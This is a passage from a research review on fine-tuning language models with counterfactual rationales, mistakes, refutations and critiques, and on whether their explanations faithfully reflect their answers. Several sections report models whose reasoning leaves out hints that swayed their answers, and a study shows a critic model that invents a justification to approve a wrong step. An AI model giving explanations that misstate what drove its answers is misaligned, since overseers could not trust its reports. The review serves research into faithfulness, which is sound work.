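In SCOTT, a counterfactual rationale supports a wrong answer, for example that the ball costs 10 cents, and the student is trained to give that answer. Unlike a refutation, the rationale doesn't explain why the answer is wrong, and neither does the keyword "[Counterfactual]", which only marks the example as unusual. Any gain in faithfulness from these examples must therefore come from training the student to make its answer follow the rationale, not from teaching it why an answer is wrong.

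Training on refutations might even make a student look less faithful on tests that plant mistakes in the reasoning, because the student may correct the mistakes instead of following them. SCOTT trains its student to follow the subtraction argument to 10 cents, so that student would look more faithful on such a test than the refutation student, even if the refutation student had taken all of the reasoning into account.

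SCOTT's training could also make the student easier to mislead with a plausible argument, because a student that reliably follows its rationale will follow a bad one. Accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal this weakness, and the researchers did not test for it. The keyword may limit this, since the student practised agreeing with wrong arguments only when "[Counterfactual]" came first.

### The same idea on newer models

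CASE gives a more recent test of training on counterfactual rationales, without SCOTT's keywords. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary reasoning together with three extra kinds of example, counting the loss on these only for the answer:

- the same question with reasoning for a wrong answer, followed by that wrong answer
- the question with a misleading hint, followed by the original reasoning and the right answer
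- the reasoning with the question removed, followed by the right answer

While the trained model answers, CASE also blocks its access to the question. The model can still use its reasoning and, on multiple-choice questions, the options. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy with and without each part.

| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed by replacing the reasoning with dots | Answers changed by swapping in reasoning for another answer |
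|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% |
| Blocking only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% |
| Training and blocking | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% |

Training alone made little difference. Counterfactual rationales train a model to follow arguments for another answer, but the original model already did so almost every time, so there was hardly any room to improve. After training, the model still did not need its own reasoning to answer most questions.

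Blocking the question made the model's answers change much more often when dots replaced its reasoning, but this follows largely from the design. A model given only dots and four options has little information to answer from, so its answers are bound to change often. Accuracy did stay high without access to the question, which shows that the model can answer from its reasoning.

On StrategyQA, the original Llama had more room to improve, changing its answer for only 61% of the swapped arguments. Training without blocking raised this to 99%. But the same training reduced the share of answers that changed with the dots from 71% to 33%, so the model's answers depended less on having an argument at all. Accuracy rose from 61% to 72%, so one explanation is that the model had learned to answer more of these questions directly. The training combined all three kinds of extra example with ordinary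 reasoning, so it is impossible to tell which of them was responsible.

*CASE* also tested three earlier faithfulness-training methods on datasets that were not used in their training. On a score that combines four tests, the original models averaged 0.366, and none of the three methods averaged higher. CASE scored 0.650, but its blocking step applies to any dataset, so the improvement does not come only from what the models had learned.

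### Rationales for every option, and rationales to avoid

About six months before SCOTT, an overlapping team used wrong answers differently in *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022). Their method has GPT-NeoX write a supporting rationale for every option, including the wrong ones, without telling it which is right. A much smaller model then reads the rationales and chooses an answer. The researchers assumed that the rationale for a wrong option would usually contain false or irrelevant claims, because true facts that support it should be hard to find. The small model thus has to judge competing arguments without any explanation of what is wrong with them.

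To make this model use the rationales, the researchers also trained it to be less confident when they hid the rationales or replaced 30% of the words in them at random. For these examples, they moved a small part of the target probability from the right answer to the other options. For instance, if there were five options and a fifth of the probability was spread evenly over all of them, the target would be 84% for the right answer instead of 100%, and 4% for each wrong option.

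| Dataset | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with ordinary training on rationales | Accuracy with PINTO | Simulator score, ordinary training → PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.7% | 59.5% | 61.7% | 18.8 → 24.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58.1% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 1.5 → 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.9% | 56.7% | 58.9% | 17.0 → 18.0 |
| QASC | 35.6% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 37.9 → 39.0 |

PINTO improved both accuracy and the simulator score on every dataset. On OpenBookQA, however, a simpler method had a slightly higher simulator score, 18.8. This method sometimes removed the question during training so that the model had to rely on the rationale.

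PINTO's results were less favourable in a stress test in which the model received rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different question with the same options. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a model trained in the ordinary way. This is evidence that PINTO used the rationales more, but the drop is small given that the rationales were for the wrong question, so most of its right answers apparently did not depend on them.

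Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QCRD*, trained students to avoid poor rationales. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote several good rationales, and an earlier version of the student wrote a poor one. The researchers set the student's sampling temperature high, which makes unlikely words more common and tends to produce garbled reasoning. In simplified form, the loss for writing rationales is:

L = loss on a good rationale − 0.2 × loss on a poor rationale

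Minimising this loss raises the probability of the good rationale and lowers that of the poor one. A separate model scores the quality of each rationale, so that training does not push the student away from its own better attempts. The penalty stops once a poor rationale is improbable enough.

On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the results depended heavily on where the poor rationales came from:

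| Poor rationales used in training | Accuracy on SVAMP |
|---|---|
| None | 67.0% |
| The student's own, at high temperature | 69.0% |
| The student's own, with no random sampling | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5's own, when they led to a minority answer | 64.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to refutations, because GPT-3.5's minority answers come closest to plausible mistakes. Pushing the student away from the reasoning behind those answers seemed to do more harm than good, possibly because a mistaken solution contains many correct steps and the penalty applies to those too. But the test has only 200 questions, and the standard error of each result is about 3 points, so all these differences could be due to chance.

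QCRD provides little evidence about faithfulness. The student produces its answer and rationale separately, in response to different instructions, so the rationale cannot affect the answer. The researchers measured accuracy and asked GPT-3.5 which explanations were better, but GPT-3.5's judgments test at most how plausible the explanations are.

### Training explanations to name what mattered

Other researchers leave the answer unchanged and train the model to explain it faithfully. This requires examples of faithful explanations, which nobody can write by hand because they depend on what the particular model does.

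Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate examples by experiment. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's predicted label fell:

influence of a word = p(label | full text) − p(label | text with the word hidden)

In "I hate waking up early", hiding "hate" might lower the probability of "negative" the most. The researchers then trained the model to express this by naming the word, rewriting the text with the word hidden, or replacing the word so that the label would change, as in "I love waking up early". They counted an explanation as faithful if making the change it implied altered the model's prediction.

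The experiments covered two sizes of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, on three classification tasks with three forms of explanation. Training improved faithfulness in 15 of the 18 combinations. For example, when the larger model explained its judgements of sentiment by replacing a word, the share of faithful explanations rose from 30% to 60%. Training the models on the correct labels instead did not generally improve faithfulness, so the gains came from the explanations and not from practice at the task.

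Models trained on one form of explanation also became more faithful in the others. A model trained to name the decisive word in sentiment questions improved on two new tasks, by 7 and 4 percentage points. Training on the other two forms did not reliably transfer to new tasks. Naming words was also the only form in which the gains held consistently when the models could use more than one word.

Most of the scores remained below 50%, partly because the test is hard to pass. In the text "I hate this awful morning", for example, hiding only "hate" or only "awful" may leave the prediction unchanged. An explanation that names the most influential word would then count as unfaithful.

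Cheah and colleagues, who rewarded models for mentioning an inserted phrase only when it changed the decision, report larger gains. They measured the correlation between whether a phrase changed the model's decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Before training, the correlation was close to zero. For single inserted words, reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If half the insertions change the decision, and wrong mentions are as common as wrong omissions, a correlation of 0.54 means that the explanation correctly mentions or omits the insertion 77% of the time.

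The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their decision. The models learned to do this fairly well, but they still did not mention the phrase when they explained their answers.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new datasets, with scores as high as 0.69, but hardly to new kinds of influence. A Llama model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints about what someone believes the answer is. Training on those hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. It is also unclear how much the training changed the models' decisions, because the researchers used the original models to determine which phrases mattered and did not measure whether the trained models still reacted the same way or answered as accurately.

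Hase and Potts worked with much larger models, up to 235 billion parameters. In their method, a simulator reads the model's reasoning on one question and predicts the model's answer to a changed version. In one setting, the original question contains a hint and the changed version does not. If the reasoning leaves out the hint's effect, the simulator predicts the wrong answer. The model then rewrites its reasoning to include the effect, and training makes the rewritten reasoning more probable and the original reasoning less probable.

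This improved hint detection by about 35 points, on a score that rewards identifying hints that influenced the answer without flagging those that didn't. Rewriting was also about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. When the questions were changed in more general ways, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The models had learned to disclose hints, but their reasoning was only slightly more useful for predicting their answers to related questions.

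The training hints had all favoured an answer, and the improvement did not extend to hints against one. A refutation is also a reason against an answer, so a model trained to acknowledge what led it to choose an answer may still not report why it rejected the alternatives.

### Explanations that would fit either answer

An explanation can also fail because it would support another answer just as well. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) asked models whether online reviews were truthful or deceptive, and why. In one example, GPT-4 cited a review's positive language both to explain why it was truthful and to explain why it was deceptive.

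Their basic measure takes the probability that the model would write an explanation given its own answer, and divides it by the probability that it would write the same text given the opposite answer. The logarithm of this ratio is close to what SCOTT's teacher computes for each token, added up over the whole explanation. Because probabilities of long texts are unreliable, the researchers used an equivalent form based on the answers:

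score = log-odds of the answer after reading the explanation − log-odds of the answer before reading it

If the model gives "deceptive" a probability of 90% before reading the explanation and 60% after, the score is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.9/0.1) = 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79. The score is negative because the explanation made the model less confident in that answer.

Between 62% and 86% of the explanations had negative scores, depending on the model, but this may overstate the problem. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer straight after reading a review, which probably made them very confident in that format. Adding even a sensible explanation to the prompt makes the format less familiar and could lower their confidence.

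For training, the researchers sampled 80 explanations for each review and paired some of the highest-scoring ones with some of the lowest-scoring ones. They then used *direct preference optimisation*, which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other. Average scores rose for all three models on both datasets, although Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero.

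To check whether the explanations had also become more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained student models to imitate the original model's judgements, using 10 or 20 examples with explanations. The students then had to predict its judgements on new reviews without seeing explanations, so they could not copy the answers from them. Students trained on the improved explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher.

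This is a better test than SCOTT's simulator score, but the original models judged reviews correctly more than 90% of the time. An explanation that taught a student to spot fake reviews would therefore help it predict the model's judgements, even if the model had relied on something else. The study also covers only one kind of task, with two possible answers per question.

### Whether refutations make reasoning more faithful

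None of these studies trained a model on refutations and measured faithfulness, so they do not show that refutations improve it. The closest positive evidence comes from SCOTT's teacher and from Zhao and Daumé. Both favoured text that fits one answer better than another, and in both cases students or simulators could predict answers better from that text. The benefit came from contrast with a wrong answer, without the text having to explain why that answer was wrong.

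Refutations could still help in a way that none of these methods does. If a model rules out 10 cents by checking the total, that written step might decide its answer, especially if it would otherwise have answered 10 cents. But training on ECQA-style texts, which reject every wrong option, could equally lead the model to write rejections routinely after it has settled on an answer.

Researchers could find out by extending SCOTT's experiment. They would train one student only on rationales for right answers, another on those plus arguments for wrong answers, and a third on those plus refutations of the same arguments, with the lengths matched. They would then need to alter the refutation, for example by changing "the total would be $1.20" to "the total would be $1.10", so that 10 cents appears to pass the check. If the third student switched to 10 cents, its answer would depend on the refutation.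 If it kept to 5 cents, they would have to check whether it had detected the false sum or had never used the refutation.

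## Solutions that contain a mistake and its correction

By 2023, work on mathematics problems had trained models on refutations, which none of those distillation methods had done. The training text contains a wrong solution followed by an explanation of the mistake, a correction, or both. Only the explanation is a refutation. The correction supplies the right step, which a model could also learn from an ordinary worked solution. Both the explanation and the correction make the text longer.

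### A mistake, an explanation and a correction

In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several language models. They had GPT-4 identify the wrong step, explain why it was wrong, and continue correctly from there.

In one example, Courtney has a jar of 80 marbles, a second jar with twice as many, and a third with a quarter as many as the first. The wrong solution adds only the second and third jars, getting 160 + 20 = 180. GPT-4's correction identifies step 3 as the mistake, explains that this step leaves out the first jar, and gives the correct total of 80 + 160 + 20 = 260.

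During training, the model reads the question and the wrong solution, and the loss covers only GPT-4's text. This trains the model to write the refutation but not the mistake. At test time it gets a question with no wrong solution to correct.

The comparison models were trained only on correct solutions, most of them written by GPT-4. The training data for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, included 32,421 of these solutions, and the new method added 12,523 corrections. MATH, another dataset, contains harder competition problems.

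| Model | GSM8K, without → with corrections | MATH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4% → 83.5% | 23.6% → 25.0% | 84.2% → 85.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2% → 77.9% | 19.7% → 20.8% | 83.1% → 84.0% |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8% → 71.7% | 19.1% → 20.4% | 78.1% → 80.8% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9% → 65.7% | 12.2% → 12.6% | 80.4% → 81.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6% → 54.1% | 8.7% → 9.4% | 76.9% → 78.8% |

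Accuracy rose in every case, though usually by less than three points. On CommonsenseQA, corrections of actual mistakes helped a little even though the ordinary rationales already discussed every option, including the wrong ones.

Some of the explanations were false. The researchers kept every correction that reached the right final answer, even though a correction can do so with a faulty explanation. In one problem, Tim has 100 fewer photos than the total of 152. The wrong solution correctly computes 152 − 100 = 52 but then assigns the 52 photos to Tom. GPT-4 identified the subtraction as the error and still reached the right answer. When the researchers checked 50 corrections by hand, they rated four as poor because GPT-4 had failed to identify the wrong step or had explained it badly.

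### Whether the explanation adds anything

The extra 12,523 examples might have helped regardless of what they contained. An and colleagues therefore turned each correction into an ordinary correct solution and trained comparison models on those. Both groups of models had the same questions and the same number of examples, but only one group's data included the mistakes and explanations. Four of the five models still did better with corrections, all except the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B.

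The researchers also trained two comparison models on additional correct solutions, to match the number of training tokens used with corrections. The models trained with corrections still scored higher, at 83.5% versus 82.1% for the largest model and 65.7% versus 64.2% for LLaMA-2-13B. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the differences are about 18 and 20 questions, so either could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, since the results were similar across models.

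To test what each part of a correction contributes, the researchers removed one part at a time and retrained LLaMA-2-70B. Accuracy dropped markedly without the explanation or the corrected solution, while removing the number of the wrong step mattered less. This is direct evidence that refutations can help as training text. However, the test was not clean, because nothing replaced the missing explanation, so the examples were also shorter.

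Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, found no such benefit. Their annotators reviewed 1,565 model answers to StrategyQA questions and 796 answers about whether a sentence on sports is plausible. For each answer they wrote a correction, chose an error type and described the error. One model had answered that the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive:

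| Kind of feedback | What the annotator supplied |
|---|---|
| Correction | No, because Robin Williams voiced the Genie and died in 2014 |
| Error type | Factual error |
| Error description | Step 2 wrongly says that he is alive, when he died in 2014 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on three tasks: answering the question correctly, naming the error type in a given answer, and describing the error. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 74.7% on the sports questions, but only from 60.4% to 60.8% on StrategyQA. The baseline was Llama 2 without fine-tuning, given four worked examples in its prompt, so the gain on sports may come simply from training on right answers to sports questions.

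Without the error descriptions, accuracy went from 61.6% to 61.1% on StrategyQA and from 75.5% to 79.5% on the sports test. Each test had about 200 questions, so both changes are within the range expected by chance, and there is no sign that the descriptions helped.

The two studies may disagree because their explanations differ in what they add to the correction and in how the model uses them. In the Genie example, the description repeats a fact already in the correction, so removing it loses almost no information. The marble explanation identifies what is wrong with the method. It also comes before the corrected solution in the same text, so the model learns to write a solution that follows from it. Joshi's model learned to describe errors as a separate task and never used a description to reach an answer.

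### Seeing errors everywhere

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether training made the model better at judging answers. They gave it StrategyQA answers that annotators had checked and asked it to identify any error.

| Model | Flawed answers it called flawed | Sound answers it called sound | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with examples in the prompt | 9.7% | 92.0% | 21.8% |
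| Llama 2 after training | 100% | 29.3% | 89.5% |

Most of this change is a switch from approving nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. The paper describes it as better calibration, but the model stated no confidence. About 86% of the test answers were flawed, so a model that always reported an error would have scored 85.7%. A fairer measure is the average of the model's accuracy on flawed answers and its accuracy on sound ones. That average rose from 51% to 65%, so the model did learn something, but it also came to reject about 70% of the sound answers. The training data probably encouraged this, since annotators had found errors in 82% of the StrategyQA answers. Other training sets that consist largely of mistakes could also teach a model to reject correct answers.

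An and colleagues looked for an effect on the mistakes themselves. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, and subtracted the perplexity of right solutions from that of wrong ones. Training on corrections widened the gap, which would be a sign of trap resistance. However, the right solutions in this comparison came from GPT-4's corrections, which were part of the new method's training data, so the gap may have widened because the model memorized them.

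### Loss masking

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) left out explanations and controlled the mistakes exactly. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms of a school. The arithmetic is easy because it is done modulo 23, which keeps every result between 0 and 22. The hard part is computing the quantities in an order that works, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known.

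Before each right step, a program inserted such a mistake with probability p, followed by a marker that means "go back". It could then insert another with the same probability. The expected number of mistakes before each right step is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

The researchers tried values of p from 0.01 to 0.5. At p = 0.5, half of all the steps are mistakes. The marker shows that the step was wrong but not why.

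Training on such text could teach a model to make the mistakes. *Loss masking* can prevent this by leaving the mistakes out of the loss, as with a refutation that the model only reads. Each token xₜ gets a weight mₜ, which is 0 if the token is masked and 1 otherwise:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a training text for the bat-and-ball question reads "10 cents", then the marker, then "5 cents". If "10 cents" is masked, training still makes the marker more likely after "10 cents" and "5 cents" more likely after the marker, but it doesn't make "10 cents" more likely after the question. An and colleagues got the same effect by putting the whole wrong solution in the prompt.

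The table shows a model's accuracy on problems that need 23 operations and its average accuracy over all the tests. The model's training problems needed at most 15 operations.

| Share of steps that are mistakes | 23-operation problems, no masking | All tests, no masking | All tests, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% | 91.8% | – |
| 5% | 83.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
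| 20% | 91.6% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Training on more mistakes led to better results, and masking made almost no difference. The amount of text cannot explain the gain, because every model trained on the same number of tokens, and those that saw more mistakes saw fewer problems.

Models trained on these texts also made few mistakes. When 20% of the training steps were wrong, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues point out that when mistakes are random, their probability is divided among many wrong continuations. If a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, and half the training steps are wrong, each right continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will choose a right one.

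This protection would be much weaker against a tempting wrong answer. If half of the training texts for the bat-and-ball question began with "10 cents", unmasked training would push the model towards giving that answer half the time. Masking may therefore matter more for refutations of plausible wrong answers than it did in these experiments.

The mistakes did not have to be genuine to help. In another version, the program took a quantity from later in the correct solution and marked it as a mistake, although the model could sometimes have computed it at that point. With a 10% insertion rate, average accuracy was 95.5%, against 94.9% for genuine mistakes. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%. The benefit seems to come from extra information about which quantities to compute later, which the marker provides without giving a reason. Every mistake in these problems has the same cause, a missing input, so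 an explanation would have added little. Errors in ordinary mathematics have many causes, so a marker alone leaves out more information there.

### Learning to correct after pretraining

Ye and colleagues also tried adding corrections after a model had pretrained on error-free solutions. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters, with *LoRA*, which freezes them and trains only small additional matrices whose capacity depends on their rank. In each case with corrections, 20% of the steps were mistakes.

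| Training | All tests, no masking | All tests, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without mistakes | 91.8% | – |
| The same, then LoRA with rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| The same, then LoRA with rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| The same, then full fine-tuning | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Pretraining with mistakes and corrections | 96.2% | 96.3% |

With the smallest matrices, fine-tuning made the model worse, and masking prevented most of the damage. A model fine-tuned with such small matrices may learn to write mistakes more easily than it learns to recover from them.

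Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. After error-free pretraining, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But when Ye and colleagues used the classifier to send the model back to try again, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on corrections raised accuracy to as much as 95%. They suggest that recovering from a mistake requires the model to revise its internal computation, and that small matrices cannot make it do so.

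They conclude that corrections belong in pretraining, but their results support a narrower claim, since full fine-tuning worked as well when it used as much data as pretraining. The benefit may depend on how much of the model can change and how many corrections it is trained on. An and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. With their original set of corrections for MATH, a variant of LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. As they added more questions, full fine-tuning improved considerably and the LoRA variant only slightly.

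*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examines a method in which a teacher with access to the solution guides a model's own attempts. The researchers replaced a quarter, half or all of this training with fine-tuning on verified corrections, which the teacher had written from the point where the model went wrong. Models trained on more corrections were better at predicting new ones, but all three versions did worse than the standard method when they had to continue from a mistake on their own. The experiment is a pilot with only about 100 training questions, but it still shows that a lower loss on corrections is poor evidence that a model will correct its own mistakes.

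### Joining wrong and right attempts

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, apply the idea to whole solutions with a method called TrajFusion. A teacher model solves each problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers. The usual practice is to train on a right solution and discard the wrong ones. TrajFusion puts up to a fixed number of wrong solutions first, in proportion to

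share of attempts that fail × number of different wrong answers

It links the attempts with stock phrases such as "Wait... that doesn't seem right. Let's try again." In one example, the teacher must compute (r + s)(s + t)(t + r) for the roots of a cubic equation. The first attempt uses a faulty identity and gets 7. After the stock phrase, a second attempt starts from the beginning and gets 73, with no mention of the faulty identity.

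The comparison models trained on the same problems and correct solutions, but without the wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Training problems | Right solutions only | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

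These gains cannot come from explanations, because the training examples contain none. They could come from the extra text, since TrajFusion adds whole solutions to many examples and trains on all of their tokens, while the comparison models got no additional text to match. Wrong solutions also contain plenty of correct mathematics. For instance, the failed attempt at the cubic gives the right sum of the roots.

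Wrong solutions can be useful even when nothing marks them as wrong. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 reasoning texts, including those with wrong answers, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A model trained only on the 421 texts with right answers scored 43.3%. The difference is two questions out of 30, and the larger set also contained more text and more hard problems. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024) also reports consistent gains from training on right and wrong rationales together.

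One of TrajFusion's experiments suggests that the choice of wrong solutions matters as well as their number. The researchers held the average number at about 1.1 per problem and varied which wrong solutions they included. Solutions that reached different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for solutions that all reached the most common wrong answer. The model may learn more from a variety of mistakes, though varied text may also be more useful than repetitive text for reasons unrelated to mistakes.

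The stock phrases carry some information, because they express doubt after a wrong attempt and approval, such as "That makes sense now," after a successful retry. To predict the right phrase, the model has to classify the attempt it has just read as right or wrong, but it does not have to find the error. When the trained DeepSeekMath model simplified a trigonometric expression, it used a false factorisation, reached a wrong answer, wrote the same stock phrase and started again. The second attempt succeeded, but the text does not show what, if anything, the model had detected.

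A diagnosis of the mistake can be as short as a stock phrase. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) gives an example in which a model multiplies the sides of a 3-by-2 rectangle to find its perimeter. The continuation contains the diagnosis "That product gives the area", followed by the sum of the four sides. Deng and colleagues could have tested the value of explanations by replacing their stock phrases with diagnoses like this one, with little change in length.

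*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a model over several rounds of basic feedback barely improved its multi-round reasoning and made its single-round answers worse.

### Wrong answers written from a diagnosis

*LegalDrill* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses explanations of mistakes without showing them to the student, a small model that answers yes/no questions about contracts, tax rules and privacy policies. A stronger model examines the student's errors and turns each diagnosis into a general instruction for reproducing the error, such as treating a right as absolute by ignoring a condition that limits it. A teacher model then follows these instructions on other questions to write plausible wrong answers, and writes a right answer to go with each.

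The student next helps to choose which pairs to use. For each answer y, the researchers ask it whether the answer is correct and compute:

s(y) = P("correct") / [P("correct") + P("incorrect")]

The difficulty of a pair is the student's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one. If the student scores the wrong answer 0.7 and the right one 0.4, the difficulty is 0.3. The researchers keep pairs above a threshold, so training concentrates on wrong answers that this student scores too highly. They first train the student on the right answers alone, then on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

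The table shows results for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion. Another model judged the reasoning and was told to reject any response with a wrong final answer. The last column is the judge's approval rate divided by accuracy, which gives the share of right answers with acceptable reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Reasoning approved | Approved share of right answers |
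|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79% → 96% | 70% → 89% | 89% → 93% |
| Contract clauses | 87% → 93% | 81% → 83% | 93% → 89% |
| Tax rules | 66% → 73% | 37% → 42% | 56% → 58% |
| Privacy policies | 47% → 85% | 30% → 59% | 64% → 69% |

Accuracy rose a lot on two of the tests. Li and colleagues also report better reasoning, but most of that improvement comes from the student getting more answers right. The share of its right answers that had acceptable reasoning changed little.

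The gains are measured against the untrained student, so they include whatever it learned from the teacher's right answers. Adding preference optimisation improved on training with the right answers alone, which suggests that the wrong answers were useful. This does not show that the diagnoses were useful, because the researchers did not compare these wrong answers with ones the teacher wrote without any instruction, or with the student's own mistakes.

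The paper's worked example also raises doubts about the diagnoses. The student had answered a question about who collects a device's network address, but the diagnosis is about precise location data. The resulting instruction describes how to judge a policy summary properly, although it was meant to reproduce a mistake. The teacher still produced a fluent wrong answer, perhaps because its prompt separately told it to reach the opposite of the correct answer.

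## Training models to write critiques or to learn from them

A *critique* assesses a given solution, points out any mistake in it and sometimes corrects it. A critique of a wrong solution usually contains a refutation, while a critique of a right one approves it. *Critique fine-tuning* trains a model to write critiques. *Critique-guided distillation* lets the model read a critique and trains it to write a better answer. For the bat-and-ball question, the training examples might look like this:

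| Method | Text the model only reads | Text it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Critique fine-tuning | The question and "The ball costs 10 cents." | "10 cents is wrong: the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20." |
| Critique-guided distillation | The question, "The ball costs 10 cents." and the critique above | "Call the ball's price x. Then 2x + $1.00 = $1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents." |

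After training, both models get new questions without a solution or a critique.

### Writing critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question x and a solution y, and trained it to write the critique c by maximising

log P(c | x, y)

The loss excludes the solution, as it did for An and colleagues' corrections. They mixed their corrections with ordinary solutions, but here the model trained only on critiques.

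The 50,000 solutions came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational websites, about two thirds of them on mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a short critique of each answer, ending with a verdict of "right" or "wrong". One answer, about cell division, included the claim that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o wrote that these come from a different process, meiosis, and that the rest of the answer was correct.

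The table compares this training with three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, each on 50,000 examples. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original WebInstruct answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| Answers that GPT-4o wrote | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
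| Critiques that GPT-4o wrote | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques gave the best average on all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat training on GPT-4o's own answers by an average of 6.7 points. Much of that lead comes from one test, Minerva-Math, where the lead was 16.6 points. The lead on the other five tests averages 4.7 points. Two of those five, AIME24 and AMC23, come from American mathematics competitions and have only 30 and 40 questions, and the lead on each was two questions.

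Critiques tend to be longer than ordinary answers, which gives the model more text to learn from. To test whether this explained the result, Wang, Yue and Chen repeated the training with critiques about as long as the answers. The model then averaged 55.2%, still 4.8 points above the best ordinary fine-tuning, so length explains at most a small part of the lead. Even training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than training on GPT-4o's answers.

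However, these results provide little evidence about the effect of training on refutations. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the solutions correct, so most of the critiques approve the solution they discuss. An approving critique confirms correct steps, much like a rationale for the right answer. The paper attributes the gain to learning to criticise wrong solutions, but it never trains on approving and refuting critiques separately.

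The researchers checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found mistakes in roughly 20%. In one case, a solution wrongly gives the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 as (−5 ± i√4191)/86. GPT-4o could not get from one line of the working to the next, so it made up a factor of √19.67 to justify the step and approved the answer. The paper's own correction, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, is also wrong. Multiplying the polynomial by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28, whose roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86.

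### Reading critiques

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, presented at the ICML conference, prepare each training example in three steps:

1. The student model answers a question x, giving y′.
2. A stronger teacher model reads x and y′ and writes a critique c.
3. The teacher reads all three and writes a refined answer ŷ.

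The student then trains to write the refined answer, with the loss

L = −log p(ŷ | x, y′, c)

In one example, the student has to find the mass of nitride ions that contain 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons in total. The student divides by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom. The critique explains that a nitride ion has gained three electrons, so the right divisor is 10. This refutation is good, but it misses a second mistake, a multiplication that is wrong by a factor of ten.

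This critique also contains the full corrected calculation, including the final answer of 5.6 grams, even though the researchers had asked the teacher not to give the full answer. The student can therefore copy the result instead of working it out. Sun and colleagues found the same problem with ECQA, where models that could see explanations during training did worse without them. Critique-guided distillation seems to avoid this problem, perhaps because the student has to write a whole worked solution rather than just choose an option. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a critic that is weaker than the student and only has to suggest a direction for revision, so the method does not depend on the critic's answer. The student reads the critique and teaches a copy of itself that does not see the critique.

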